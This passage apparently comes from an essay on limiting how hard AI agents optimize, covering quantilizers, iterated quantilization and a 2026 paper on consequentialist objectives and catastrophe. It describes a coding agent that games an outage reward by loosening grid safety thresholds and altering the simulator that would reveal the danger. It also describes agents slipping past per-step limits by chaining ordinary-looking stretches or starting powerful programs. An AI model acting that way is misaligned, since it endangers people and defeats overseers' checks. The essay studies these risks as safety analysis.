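A limit on each step or episode gets looser as a run gets longer. This happens with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of what its base policy would do. In the earlier example of an optimizer built over four episodes, each part had a base probability of 0.67 per cent. A quantilizer that picks from the top 0.67 per cent of each episode could finish one part every time and complete the optimizer in four episodes. If it instead picked once from the top 0.67 per cent of complete four-episode plans, it could finish the optimizer in at most about one in three million runs.

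A limit on complete plans also covers what the optimizer does later in the run, so an agent gains nothing by building a tool in one episode and using it in the next. But the limit rules out most long jobs. The base policy would complete the 500-step job about once in 10²³ runs, and an agent 148 times as likely to complete it would still almost never succeed. Developers would also have to rank complete plans before the agent began, when they knew least about how those plans would turn out.

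Iterated quantilization is a compromise that applies the limit to one short stretch at a time. The base policy gets ten steps in a row right 35 per cent of the time, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 35 per cent of ten-step stretches can get every stretch right. Each stretch becomes at most 2.9 times as likely as under the base policy, but the full run of fifty stretches needed to complete the job becomes nearly 10²³ times as likely. The same method could complete a harmful plan.

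Whether this is dangerous depends on how the agent ranks the stretches. If it ranks them by how much they contribute to a distant goal, it can reach that goal through fifty stretches that each look ordinary. A safer agent ranks each stretch only by how good the user thinks the situation is when the stretch ends, so it isn't steering toward anything beyond the next evaluation.

In chess, such an agent would keep finding sequences of moves that led to positions its user thought were good but could have reached only with luck. It would play much better than the user but worse than a program that simply tried to win. This approach relies heavily on the user's judgement, and people misjudge many of the strongest moves in chess. A stretch in which the agent starts a program is even harder to judge, because the files may look fine at the next evaluation and the program may do something harmful a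 week later. To judge delegated work, the user therefore has to evaluate what the program is likely to do as well as what it has done so far.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, whichever actions it uses to get there. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Causing this harm takes capability, since an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted.

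They prove a lower limit on how much information developers would need to give such an agent about what they really want. Let a be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a fully capable agent could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. Let s be the lowest acceptable value, and b roughly the value the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The information needed is at least

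(1/a) × [s × log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

bits. If a is one in a million, s is 0.5 and b is 0.001, this comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle at all. The argument needs safe outcomes to be far rarer than that. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because describing one possible future of the coding agent, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and developers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

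The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Even in a second version, which lets groups of similar outcomes share a value, the authors expect the requirement to remain enormous. But people can rule out a huge range of bad futures with an instruction as short as "don't touch the safety thresholds". I think the main uncertainty in applying the result is how much an AI can learn from such instructions.

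Marklund's group calls its positive result Goldilocks' Law. It says that a limited agent can do better than both an unlimited agent and one that knows nothing. The limit is a KL penalty on how far the agent's choice among complete policies moves from an even mixture of the best policies available without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. However little information the developers provide, there is some reward and some penalty weight for which the agent does better than that mixture. The proof doesn't show how to find that reward or weight, or that the improvement would be large. The group acknowledges that limiting capability also limits the value an AI can produce, and suggests letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works.

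Because this penalty applies to complete policies, it covers everything that follows from them, including the work of tools. But it doesn't penalize delegation any more heavily. Suppose the mixture contains a million equally weighted policies, and a thousand of them start a useful program. Ensuring that the agent follows any one of those thousand adds 6.9 nats to the penalty. If only one policy does the job directly, choosing it adds 13.8 nats.

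Tools may also undermine the assumption that an agent without knowledge is harmless. A robot with an untrained network just falls over, whatever its goal. But an untrained agent on a computer where one short command starts a powerful optimizer might type that command by accident. A limit on an agent's capability therefore has to account for the most capable system the agent can start.
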